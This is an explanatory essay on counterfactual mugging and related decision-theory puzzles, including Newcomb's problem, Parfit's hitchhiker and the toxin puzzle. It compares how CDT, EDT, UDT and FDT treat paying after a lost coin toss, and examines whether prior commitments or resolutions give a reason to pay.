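# Counterfactual mugging: refusing a finite number of times, and the role of prior commitments

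## What is counterfactual mugging, and what is in dispute?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Omega, an honest being who reliably predicts what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The difficulty is deciding whether to pay the $100 after seeing tails, when you can no longer get the $10,000.

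Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision-making. A comment under the post points to an earlier case of this kind, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 and credited to Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give a beggar a penny. A god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny had a beggar stood there instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions to do best by present expectations, and then to stick to the plan. Under that rule, even a selfish traveller gives the penny. Because the meetings recur daily, though, a generous traveller does collect gold on other days, and Nesov's version removes that compensation. Gary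 Drescher, who wrote the book *Good and Real*, had also argued for giving up a smaller sum for a larger reward that chance had already ruled out, and he thought Nesov's version was clearer and more dramatic than his own.

### The value of paying, before and after the toss

Nesov's case for paying starts from the moment before the toss, with both outcomes still open. Someone who would pay loses $100 on tails and receives $10,000 on heads, and each outcome has a probability of one half:

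0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950

Someone who would refuse gives Omega nothing on tails and so gets nothing on heads, which makes refusal worth $0. But once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 for certain and refusing costs nothing.

| | Tails | Heads | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
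| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The value calculated before the toss is the value of a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might face. "Pay if Omega asks" is a policy, and an agent can have it whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Omega can reward it on heads. The value calculated after the toss is the value of a single act, handing over the money, given the known outcome of the coin.

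An agent who chooses by after-the-toss value is updateful. It revises its probabilities when it learns something new, and it gives no weight to outcomes it knows did not happen. An updateless agent instead performs the act required by the policy that looked best before the information arrived. It knows the coin landed tails and uses that knowledge to find which act the policy prescribes, but it does not choose the policy again with the heads outcome excluded.

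Counterfactual mugging does not require a predictor with superhuman powers. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card at random, either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob cannot read her face, but he reasons well about what she would do. He then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws Low and shows it, *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so *p* is 1 and she loses $1. If the two cards are equally likely, this policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, *p* is 0.5 and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. Never showing the card therefore loses her less on average, but when she draws Low, she loses 25 cents that she could have avoided by showing it.

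### What the stipulations rule out

Several easy reasons to pay suggest themselves, and Nesov wrote the problem so as to remove them.

You learn of the deal only after the toss, at the same time as the result, so you have no chance to commit beforehand. With notice, you could have made a binding commitment, which removes an option or attaches a penalty to it. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you refuse to pay Omega $100.

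Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic, with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in mind. According to that interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Someone who accepts this view might pay out of concern for another self, just as real, who saw heads and collected the money. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches and that you do not care about the rest.

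In Nesov's version, Omega offers the deal only once, and you will never see Omega again. According to LessWrong's reference entry on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, argued that most people say yes once they imagine Omega as a regular part of the world who makes such offers all the time. In that setting, unlike in Nesov's version, paying now can bring gains in later rounds, so even an agent who cares only about the consequences of its acts has reason to pay.

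Finally, paying changes nothing else in the actual world. A commenter under Nesov's post proposed an everyday version in which a friend named Bob buys you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery while you are out, picks the losing one, and asks you for the $100 it cost him. Another commenter thought you owed Bob the money. Others objected that the cases differ, because you have a long-standing friendship with Bob and would like him to do you such favours again. Those reasons don't apply to Omega, because paying it would neither preserve a friendship nor encourage future favours.

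The $4,950 figure also assumes that Omega is the only predictor worth considering. A commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying answered that Omega has in fact turned up and No-mega has not. Another commenter found this inconsistent, because it allows updating on Omega's arrival but not on the coin. The objection has some force, because "before the toss" has to mean a point at which you knew about Omega's game but not how the coin would land, and in Nesov's story you were never at that point. The $4,950 is what the policy would have been worth to you if you had been.

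### Four decision theories and two older problems

Philosophers had been arguing about reliable predictors for decades before counterfactual mugging was proposed, mostly over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a standard version in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

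Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains, so a CDT agent takes both. In counterfactual mugging, the only effect of paying on tails is losing $100, so a CDT agent refuses.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so the expected value is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both boxes. But a follower of EDT refuses Omega's request too, because once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying is evidence only of being $100 poorer.

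Nesov linked his puzzle to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In it, Yudkowsky acknowledged the common complaint that it is easy to argue in words for taking one box but hard to produce a precise theory that does so without absurd results elsewhere. The theories that recommend paying Omega are attempts at such a theory.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the response or policy with the highest expected value under its prior, the probabilities it held before any observation. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. An agent following UDT pays, because the prior gives heads and tails equal weight and the policy of paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950.

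Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including in a predictor's model of the agent. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The formula in their paper also favours paying Omega. An agent applying it still counts outcomes that an observation has ruled out. The observation only determines which output the agent is choosing, here the output for "tails, and Omega asks". Omega's prediction on heads depends on that same output, so paying has an expected value of $4,950. Whether Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory, favours paying was less clear, and in 2009 he listed counterfactual mugging among the problems he could not solve with it.

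Parfit's hitchhiker is closer to Omega's request than Newcomb's problem is, because in both cases someone is asked to pay after the uncertainty has gone. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers you a lift to the city if you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value your survival at $1,000,000. Once in the city, a follower of CDT sees nothing to gain by paying, and a follower of EDT refuses because paying would be news that they are $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver very probably leaves them there. A follower of FDT pays, and so usually gets the lift.

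A reason to pay the driver may not be a reason to pay Omega, because the two cases differ in who benefits. The LessWrong entry marks this difference by distinguishing "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" problems. The hitchhiker survives because she is the kind of person who pays, and the person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem usually gets a million. In both problems, the disposition to give something up benefits the person who gives it up, in the situation that person is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a possible self who saw heads, and the person who pays gets nothing. Success with the driver and with Newcomb's predictor is therefore some evidence for updateless choice, but it does not by itself show what someone who has lost Omega's toss would gain by paying.

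### The exchange of December 2019

Ten years after Nesov's post, according to the LessWrong entry, people generally agreed that anyone who can commit in advance to paying should do so. CDT supports this, since a commitment made before Omega's prediction is a cause of that prediction. People still disagreed about whether someone who had made no commitment should pay.

On 17 December 2019, Chris Leong posted a question under LessWrong's *counterfactual mugging* tag, asking why someone who has already lost the toss should pay. He took his statement of the problem from LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Leong himself leaned towards paying, but he thought the usual justifications were weaker than their supporters believed. One justification is that you would have committed to paying if you had known. Leong replied that you did not know and did not commit, and that anyone who wants you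 to act as though you had must explain why.

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *Embedded Agency*, defended paying. He sees decision theory as thinking that people do ahead of time to guide their later choices. Judged ahead of time, paying has the higher expected value, and an agent who has absorbed this argument will still accept it when Omega appears. Demski conceded that an agent has to start somewhere and may refuse some requests before it settles on paying, much as a learner makes a finite number of mistakes, but he held that it should not keep refusing forever. He also appealed to the older argument that you should always consider what you would have committed to beforehand.

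Demski and Leong both favoured committing to pay in future cases, and Leong said during their exchange that one should reason updatelessly. They disagreed about what justifies doing so, and in particular about whether Demski's justification applies to someone with no past cases to learn from and no future ones to prepare for.

Leong had in mind someone who meets Omega only once. For that person, permission to refuse any finite number of times sounds like permission to refuse, and it is unclear whether Demski's "in general" leaves any duty to pay. It is also unclear what force a hypothetical commitment has, meaning one the agent would have made if given the chance. Unlike a signed contract, it doesn't change the consequences of refusing, so if it gives you a reason to pay, that reason must come from somewhere else. The small sum complicates the question too, because a person might hand over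 $100 just in case the argument for paying is right. Leong replaced the money with a hand, which you lose on tails so that Omega would have saved your life on heads, and asked whether what you would have committed to still settles what you should do.

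## Why might someone who is asked only once keep the money?

The case for refusing takes only a few lines. Suppose you care about nothing except how much money you end up with, and Omega has just told you that the coin landed tails. You could then reason like this:

1. You know that the coin landed tails.
2. When you compare two options, anything you knew before choosing stays the same in both.
3. So you compare paying on tails with keeping the money on tails. Paying leaves you $100 poorer, and keeping the money costs you nothing.
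4. You should take the option that leaves you with more money, so you should keep the $100.

Supporters of paying usually respond that someone who refuses on tails would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. Leong expected this response and agrees that this is true, but he doubts that the missed reward matters to a person who knows the coin did not land heads. He never denied that the policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss, so repeating this doesn't explain why the heads outcome should still count.

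A lottery shows why keeping the money is a natural position. If a $100 ticket pays $10,000 on heads, it has an expected profit of $4,900 before the toss. Nobody would buy the ticket after tails, though everyone could still agree that it had been a bargain. A supporter of paying can object that lottery prizes don't depend on whether you would buy a losing ticket, whereas Omega rewards you on heads for what you would do on tails. That difference explains why a policy of paying is valuable before the toss, but it doesn't explain why that earlier value should give you a reason to pay once you have lost.

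### The contrast with Newcomb's problem

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem often explain that they are acting as they would have committed to act. Leong thinks this reasoning works there, for a reason that doesn't apply in counterfactual mugging when the coin lands tails. When you face the two boxes, you wish you had been committed to taking one. If you then take one, as though you had been committed, you learn that in effect you were, and that the million is almost certainly in the box.

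With Omega, by contrast, once you know the coin landed tails, you would rather not have been committed to paying. If you refuse, you learn that you weren't committed, and you keep your $100. Paying would show you that Omega would have given you $10,000 on heads, but you wouldn't get that money because the coin landed tails.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, you can see into both boxes. The first holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the second if and only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you see that both are full. A follower of EDT, who takes one box when the second is opaque, now takes both, because she already knows the million is there. A follower of FDT still leaves the $1,000.

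Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case of mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer holds information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then receives her letter.

| Problem | What you know when you choose | CDT | EDT | FDT |
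| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Nothing certain about the opaque box | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Transparent Newcomb | Both boxes are full | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Mechanical blackmail | The letter has arrived | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Followers of EDT and FDT agree in the first row and disagree in every row where the agent has already seen how things turned out. So you can think that a predictor's forecast matters, take one box in Newcomb's problem, and still keep Omega's $100. Timeless decision theory seems to have recommended both choices. FDT and UDT replaced it partly because it failed on counterfactual mugging, according to the terminology notes to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research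 Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

Refusing also relies on a weaker principle than CDT. CDT holds fixed everything the act cannot cause, including things the agent does not know, such as the contents of an opaque box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends this stronger principle. It starts from the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that you may as well smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. The paper then moves in steps from that case to Newcomb's problem, to find the step at which a critic of CDT first disagrees. Someone who refuses Omega does not have to take a side in that argument, because they hold fixed only what Omega has told them.

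### Which side is winning?

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argued that rational agents should win, and that they should drop any rule of reasoning that makes them lose. If people who take one box get rich, you can simply take one box. Leong applied the same argument to Omega. If people who keep their money on tails have more money, you can simply keep yours. He noted that Nesov had made this argument too. To Leong, refusing looks more like winning, and appealing to what would have happened on heads looks more like following the kind of abstract rule Yudkowsky told people to drop.

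Demski answered that you should judge winning from the point at which you choose a decision procedure, and that paying wins by that standard. He and Leong count different groups of people. Suppose 1,000 people would pay and 1,000 would refuse, each meets Omega once, and half of each group sees tails. The payers collect $5,000,000 on heads and lose $50,000 on tails, an average gain of $4,950 each, while the refusers gain nothing. But among the 1,000 people who saw tails, every payer is $100 worse off than every refuser.

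Yudkowsky and Soares try to break this kind of tie by asking what you would want for someone you love. They write that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. That seems right for a daughter who has yet to meet Omega. But if the coin has already landed tails and Omega is asking her for the money, a parent who cares only about her bank balance will hope she keeps it.

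### A good disposition and a bad act

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gave a general defence of judging an act by the situation the agent is actually in. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He starts from what he calls standard lore among decision theorists, that it can sometimes be better for you to be irrational. Someone known to refuse blackmailers, whatever the consequences, will rarely be blackmailed, but it does not follow that refusing is the right thing to do once someone is blackmailing them.

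In Schwarz's example, you can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and you are certain that you will never be in such a position again. On Schwarz's reading of FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He finds this insane, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" when you are already being blackmailed.

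Someone who thinks this way can refuse Omega and still agree that, before the toss, it would have been good to be disposed to pay. They deny only that paying is a good act on tails. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Elias Schmied considers a version of CDT that assesses dispositions and rules as well as acts. He notes that with a deterministic coin, the heads outcome no longer counts once you learn of tails, even when you are assessing dispositions. So, at least in the one-off case, someone who has lost the toss has no selfish reason to pay or to be disposed to pay.

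In another post, Schwarz raises a related difficulty for theories that favour taking one box. Suppose you morally ought to do whatever will in fact turn out best. In Newcomb's problem, you know that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. If taking one box is the rational choice, then a morally perfect person could be irrational for doing what she knows she ought to do. The difficulty is even clearer with Omega's request, because on tails you know exactly what each act will bring about.

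Defenders of FDT answer that their theory does better overall. Schwarz agrees that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average than selfish people who follow CDT, partly because they face better choices. But he would rather compare the theories across a wide range of problems, ignoring how people came to face them, and he thinks CDT usually does better on that test. He admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

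In 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's post suggested treating each thought experiment like a unit test, a small check that programmers run on a piece of software. Each problem would be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and the best decision theory would be the one whose strategies score highest. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as success. With Omega, that means deciding whether the program starts before the coin toss or after the coin lands tails.

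### Do you know that the coin landed tails?

Some defenders of FDT attack the refuser's first premise instead. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, published in August 2025 by the LessWrong writer Heighn, does so with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a coin and, depending on the result, puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms. You wake with no memory of which room it was, and a box appears. It holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so you should take it. Heighn argues that it is pointless to ask whether you should take it "if the coin landed tails", because you can't tell whether it did.

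Heighn thinks counterfactual mugging has the same structure if Omega makes its prediction by simulating you. If the coin lands heads, a simulated Omega tells a simulated you that it landed tails, and the simulated you has the same experience as a real person who lost the toss. So if you were told "tails", you would be unsure whether the real coin had landed tails.

This is a good reply to someone who believes that Omega might be simulating them, but it changes the problem. Nesov's Omega is completely honest, and in his story it doesn't have to predict people by creating copies who hear a false report. One commenter under Heighn's post imagined a predictor that analyses your brain instead. You would then have no special reason to suspect you were a simulation, yet FDT would apparently still recommend paying. Another commenter confirmed that followers of FDT don't have to wonder whether they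 are simulated. So doubt about the coin cannot be FDT's general reason for paying, though it might be a reason in some versions of the case.

A commenter on Schwarz's post quoted a similar reply to him by the LessWrong user dxu. Dxu argued that the person who receives the blackmail letter might be the real you or only a hypothetical you, and that your decision determines which. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He saw roughly what dxu meant but found no argument that it should affect a rational choice.

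### Must you hold known facts fixed?

That leaves the second premise, which is the weakest. Yudkowsky and Soares openly reject it. They think agents should consider that acting differently might have changed what they observed. Someone who follows FDT and receives the blackmail letter compares a world in which she pays $1,000 with a world in which the letter probably never came. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly sends letters to 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000, so she refuses, even though she is holding the letter and is about to lose $1,000,000. She would pay only if the error rate were above 0.1%.

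Critics answer with cases in which ignoring a known fact seems absurd. The best known is Bomb, from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. The bomb is there because a predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, predicted that you would take the right box. She would not have put it there if she had predicted that you would take the left one. MacAskill argues that FDT tells you to take the left box, because people who do so almost always save $100 and come to no harm.

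In Schwarz's case, you are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against children, you might never have existed, so it seems you should have the child in order to have been born. Critics in the post's comments replied that the father's position could not have been the same, since his own existence did not depend on his choice in the way yours does. Schwarz answered that you need only have reason to believe it was the same.

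These examples persuade many people, but they are mostly appeals to intuition. Schwarz himself says that neither side can prove its verdict on the blackmail case from neutral premises. The number of experts on each side doesn't settle much either. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that he thinks no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. He had previously counted Benjamin Levinstein, who presented the theory with Soares in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), as one who did, but he corrected this.

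Defenders of FDT also answer these cases by saying that people who follow FDT almost never end up in them. A commenter told Schwarz that they never would if the predictor were perfect, and Schwarz replied that his predictors make mistakes. But this defence does not work for Omega, however accurate Omega is, because half of the people who would pay see the coin land tails.

A deeper difference is that no prediction about you caused the coin to land tails. It would have landed tails whether you were going to pay or refuse. The blackmail letter, the full box and the bomb are all there because of a prediction about you, so it makes some sense to ask whether they would have been there if you were disposed to choose differently. Philosophers still argue about how to answer such questions. *Backwards counterfactuals* (Rennick and McDonnell, 2025), for example, proposes a new account of what to hold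 fixed.

You could therefore narrow the second premise, so that you hold fixed only the known facts that don't depend on your decision, even through a prediction of it. You would then leave the $1,000 in the transparent boxes and refuse the blackmailer, much as a follower of FDT does, but you would still keep the $100 Omega asks for. A supporter of paying has to reject this narrower premise too, and say that an outcome can count in your decision even though you know it didn't happen and your choice had no bearing on whether it happened. Followers of UDT and FDT accept this.

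One argument for paying is that refusing makes information harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. She would also pay not to hear the result of Omega's toss. If she has to decide before hearing it, she agrees to pay on tails, and the game is worth $4,950 to her. If she hears it first, she will refuse on tails, Omega will predict this, and the game is worth nothing. She would therefore give up almost $4,950 to stay ignorant, which is odd for a rational person.

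Refusing does have that disadvantage, but only for someone who has not yet heard the result. You have heard it, and ignoring it now would not get you the $10,000. The information argument is a good reason to act before the coin lands, by arranging not to hear the result or by binding yourself to pay.

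## What changes if a commitment was made before the coin was tossed?

Suppose that Omega explains the game before tossing the coin, and you expect that you will want to keep your $100 if you lose. You could make a binding commitment to pay, such as a contract, or you could resolve to pay, with nothing outside you to enforce it. Almost nobody disputes that you should pay once a binding commitment is in force. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years, mostly using other examples, about whether a resolution gives you any reason to follow through.

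### A contract with a penalty

Under the $1,000 contract in *Counterfactual Mugging*, you lose $100 on tails if you pay and $1,000 if you refuse, so you pay. You can justify this without giving any weight to what would have happened on heads.

Any penalty above $100 has the same effect, because you never incur it. A smaller penalty is worse than none. With a penalty of $50, you would still refuse on tails and lose the $50. Omega would predict this and give you nothing on heads, so the contract would cost you $25 on average.

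Someone who would otherwise refuse gets nothing from Omega's game. With the contract, she gets $4,950 on average, minus any fee for arranging it. If she is risk-neutral (she cares only about the average), any fee below $4,950 is worth paying. With a fee of $4,000, she gains $6,000 on heads and loses $4,100 on tails, for an average gain of $950. A more cautious person might not accept that gamble. Someone who would pay Omega anyway doesn't need the contract.

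These figures assume that Omega takes the contract into account. Let *r* be the probability that it does, let *c* be the fee, and suppose that Omega otherwise predicts that you will refuse. The contract is then worth:

0.5 × *r* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 − *c* = $5,000*r* − $50 − *c*

If Omega is certain to take the contract into account, your expected gain is $4,950 − *c*. If Omega is certain to overlook it, you lose the fee and another $50 on average, because you still have to pay on tails and get no reward on heads. A free contract is worth having if *r* is above 1%.

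All four decision theories recommend paying once you have signed the contract, so paying under it is no evidence for any of these theories over the others. A follower of CDT pays because refusing would cause her to lose $1,000, and a follower of EDT pays because refusing would be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Followers of UDT and FDT would have paid without a contract, and Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT because its followers have to spend money on such arrangements.

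### When you have to commit

Signing is only worthwhile if you do it before you know the result. Once you have heard that the coin landed tails, signing would just give you a $1,000 incentive to pay $100. Signing can be worthwhile after the coin has landed if you haven't heard the result, because as far as you know, both outcomes are still possible.

The timing of Omega's prediction also matters. If Omega predicts after the agent signs, the contract helps to cause the $10,000 reward, so a follower of CDT will sign. If Omega made its prediction yesterday, signing today can't change it. A follower of CDT then expects to pay a fee and possibly lose $100 for no gain, so she doesn't sign. A follower of EDT signs, because signing is good evidence that Omega foresaw the contract and predicted that she would pay. So the theories agree about what to do under a contract but can disagree about whether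 to sign one, for the same reason they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

### Can you simply decide to pay?

Breaking a resolution carries no penalty, so if a resolution gives you a reason to pay, it must do so in some other way. The standard test case comes from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will arrive hours before the time for drinking.

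You would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it.

A binding commitment would solve the problem. In Kavka's story, your son suggests hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Kavka concludes that without these methods, forming the intention to drink is impossible or extremely difficult. He thinks reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

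He allows for one exception, a person who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself. If she would rather lose $100 than break a resolution to pay Omega, her pride works just like the penalty in Nesov's contract.

For everyone else, Kavka's difficulty applies to Omega too. Suppose Omega gives you notice but forbids contracts. By Kavka's reasoning, you can't sincerely resolve to pay, because you can foresee that if you see tails, you will have no reason to pay and a good reason not to. Omega is also harder to satisfy than the billionaire, who rewards the intention alone. Someone who managed to form that intention and then changed her mind would keep the million. But a resolution to pay Omega that you would abandon on tails earns you nothing on heads, because Omega's reward depends on what you would actually do.

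*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular answer, which is that a reason for intending an act must also be a reason for performing it. On this view, the million is the wrong kind of reason for intending to drink because it is not a reason to drink. Morauta (2010) disagrees, arguing that there can be reasons to intend an act that are not reasons to perform it. Even if he is right, this gives little support to paying, because the $4,950 might be a reason to resolve to pay, but that would not make it a reason to hand over $100 on tails.

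### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen thought that a rational person could carry out a plan just because it had been the best plan to adopt. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he called such a person a resolute chooser. She adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it, even when she would choose differently if starting afresh. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts what she will prefer later and rejects any plan that she would not carry out.

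McClennen's distinction predates Nesov's work, but it also applies to Omega's game. A sophisticated chooser who knows about the game in advance looks for a contract that binds her to pay, and if she can't get one, the game is worth nothing to her. A resolute chooser decides in advance to pay on tails and then does, so she averages $4,950 without paying for a contract. This is a good reason, before the toss, to want to be resolute, but it doesn't explain why someone who can reconsider after seeing tails shouldn't.

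In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier proposed an account of when a commitment should constrain you. In his main example, your neighbour will help you harvest your crops next week only if she expects you to help with hers the week after. You are about to retire to Florida and don't care what happens to her, so once she has helped you, helping her would only make you worse off. But she can tell whether you are sincere. If at each moment you do whatever is best for you from then on, you can't sincerely assure her of your help, and you will have to harvest alone.

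Gauthier thinks you should honour a commitment only if, when the time comes to act, you expect honouring it to leave you better off than if you had made no commitment at all. Suppose you promise to meet someone come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. He thinks you may break that promise. Helping your neighbour passes the test, because you do better by exchanging help than by harvesting alone. Gauthier also says you should drink the toxin, because a day's illness and a million dollars is better than neither.

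Paying Omega once, on tails, fails Gauthier's test, because it leaves you $100 worse off than if you had never resolved to pay. Gauthier discusses a version of the harvest with a similar structure, in which chance affects how much you benefit. If you and your neighbour help each other, you get 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If neither of you helps, you get 5. Beforehand, exchanging help has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for you, so it seems rational to assure her that you will help whatever happens. But if you are unlucky, keeping your word leaves you with 0, when you would have had 5 without the assurance, so by Gauthier's test you should then break your word.

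Your neighbour can work this out too. She gets 9 if neither of you helps and 10 if you are certain to return her help. If you will return it only when you are lucky, her expected payoff from helping is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she doesn't help, and you end up with 5. Gauthier recognised this as a real drawback of his view. He had previously held that you should honour a commitment if it was rational when you made it and circumstances are as you envisaged. On that view, someone who had resolved to pay Omega should pay. He gave it up because it requires you to disregard your later discovery that the commitment did not benefit you.

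A resolution to pay Omega is more like a threat than like the neighbours' agreement. You have to return your neighbour's help only if your assurance succeeded in getting you hers, whereas you have to carry out a threat only when it has failed, and you have to pay Omega only when you have missed the reward. This is why carrying out a failed threat normally does not pass Gauthier's test.

Gauthier made an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still do better than it would have without the policy. Similarly, someone who meets Omega often, and has won on heads or can expect to, should pay on tails. In the one-off case, there are no other rounds to make up for the loss. You could try to treat paying Omega as part of a broader policy, such as keeping every resolution that was reasonable when you made it, which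 may have benefited you greatly in the rest of your life. Gauthier doesn't say how broad a policy may be, so his view may allow paying even in the one-off case.

Michael Bratman, who also gave plans a central role in rational action, disagreed with Gauthier about the toxin. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman thought resolute choice too restrictive, because it doesn't let people change their plans when they come to rank their options differently. But he also thought people should sometimes stick to a plan despite their current ranking, which sophisticated choice can't explain. In his 1999 paper *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, he instead proposed a no-regret view, under which it matters how you would later look back on keeping or dropping the plan.

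On Bratman's view, someone who decides to have only one drink at dinner, and then wants a second, should stick to her plan if she would regret the second drink the next morning. But with a million dollars in the bank, you would not regret leaving the toxin undrunk. And if you care only about your own money, you would not regret keeping $100 after the coin landed tails. Bratman's view therefore seems to favour refusing to pay Omega, even if you had resolved to.

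### Rational irrationality

Gauthier and McClennen both tie the rationality of forming an intention to the rationality of acting on it. Mele criticises both accounts in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996). Derek Parfit argues against Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

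In Parfit's Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, so that the robber can see that threatening you is pointless. While drugged, you beat your children because you love them and burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber already knows that the drug works. Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational but that the acts are plainly irrational.

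A supporter of paying could answer that the drugged parent is no longer reasoning, whereas someone who pays Omega is. This answer doesn't work against Parfit's other main example, in which you are on a desert island with someone who regularly tries to enslave you by threatening to set off a bomb. Each of you can tell what the other intends, so you train yourself to ignore threats, and this saves your life. Later, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so you would soon be free if you gave in. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to ignore this threat and die, even though your disposition to ignore threats once saved you. If he is right, past gains from a policy are not always enough to justify following it now, which weakens the case for paying Omega under some broader policy.

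A commenter on Nesov's post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you had better pay when Omega asks. Parfit's reasoning suggests that this doesn't follow, because he thinks, like Schwarz, that a disposition worth having can lead to an irrational act. On this view, paying Omega on tails would be irrational for someone who cared only about their own money and faced no penalty for refusing.

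Gauthier objected to such views because they require rational people to find ways around their own rationality. To win the billionaire's million, it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth, ready to release the toxin in the morning. He argued that it must then be rational to make up your mind to drink, which gets you the million without the uncomfortable night. His opponents can agree that making up your mind would be better, if you could do it, and still deny that drinking would be rational when the time came.

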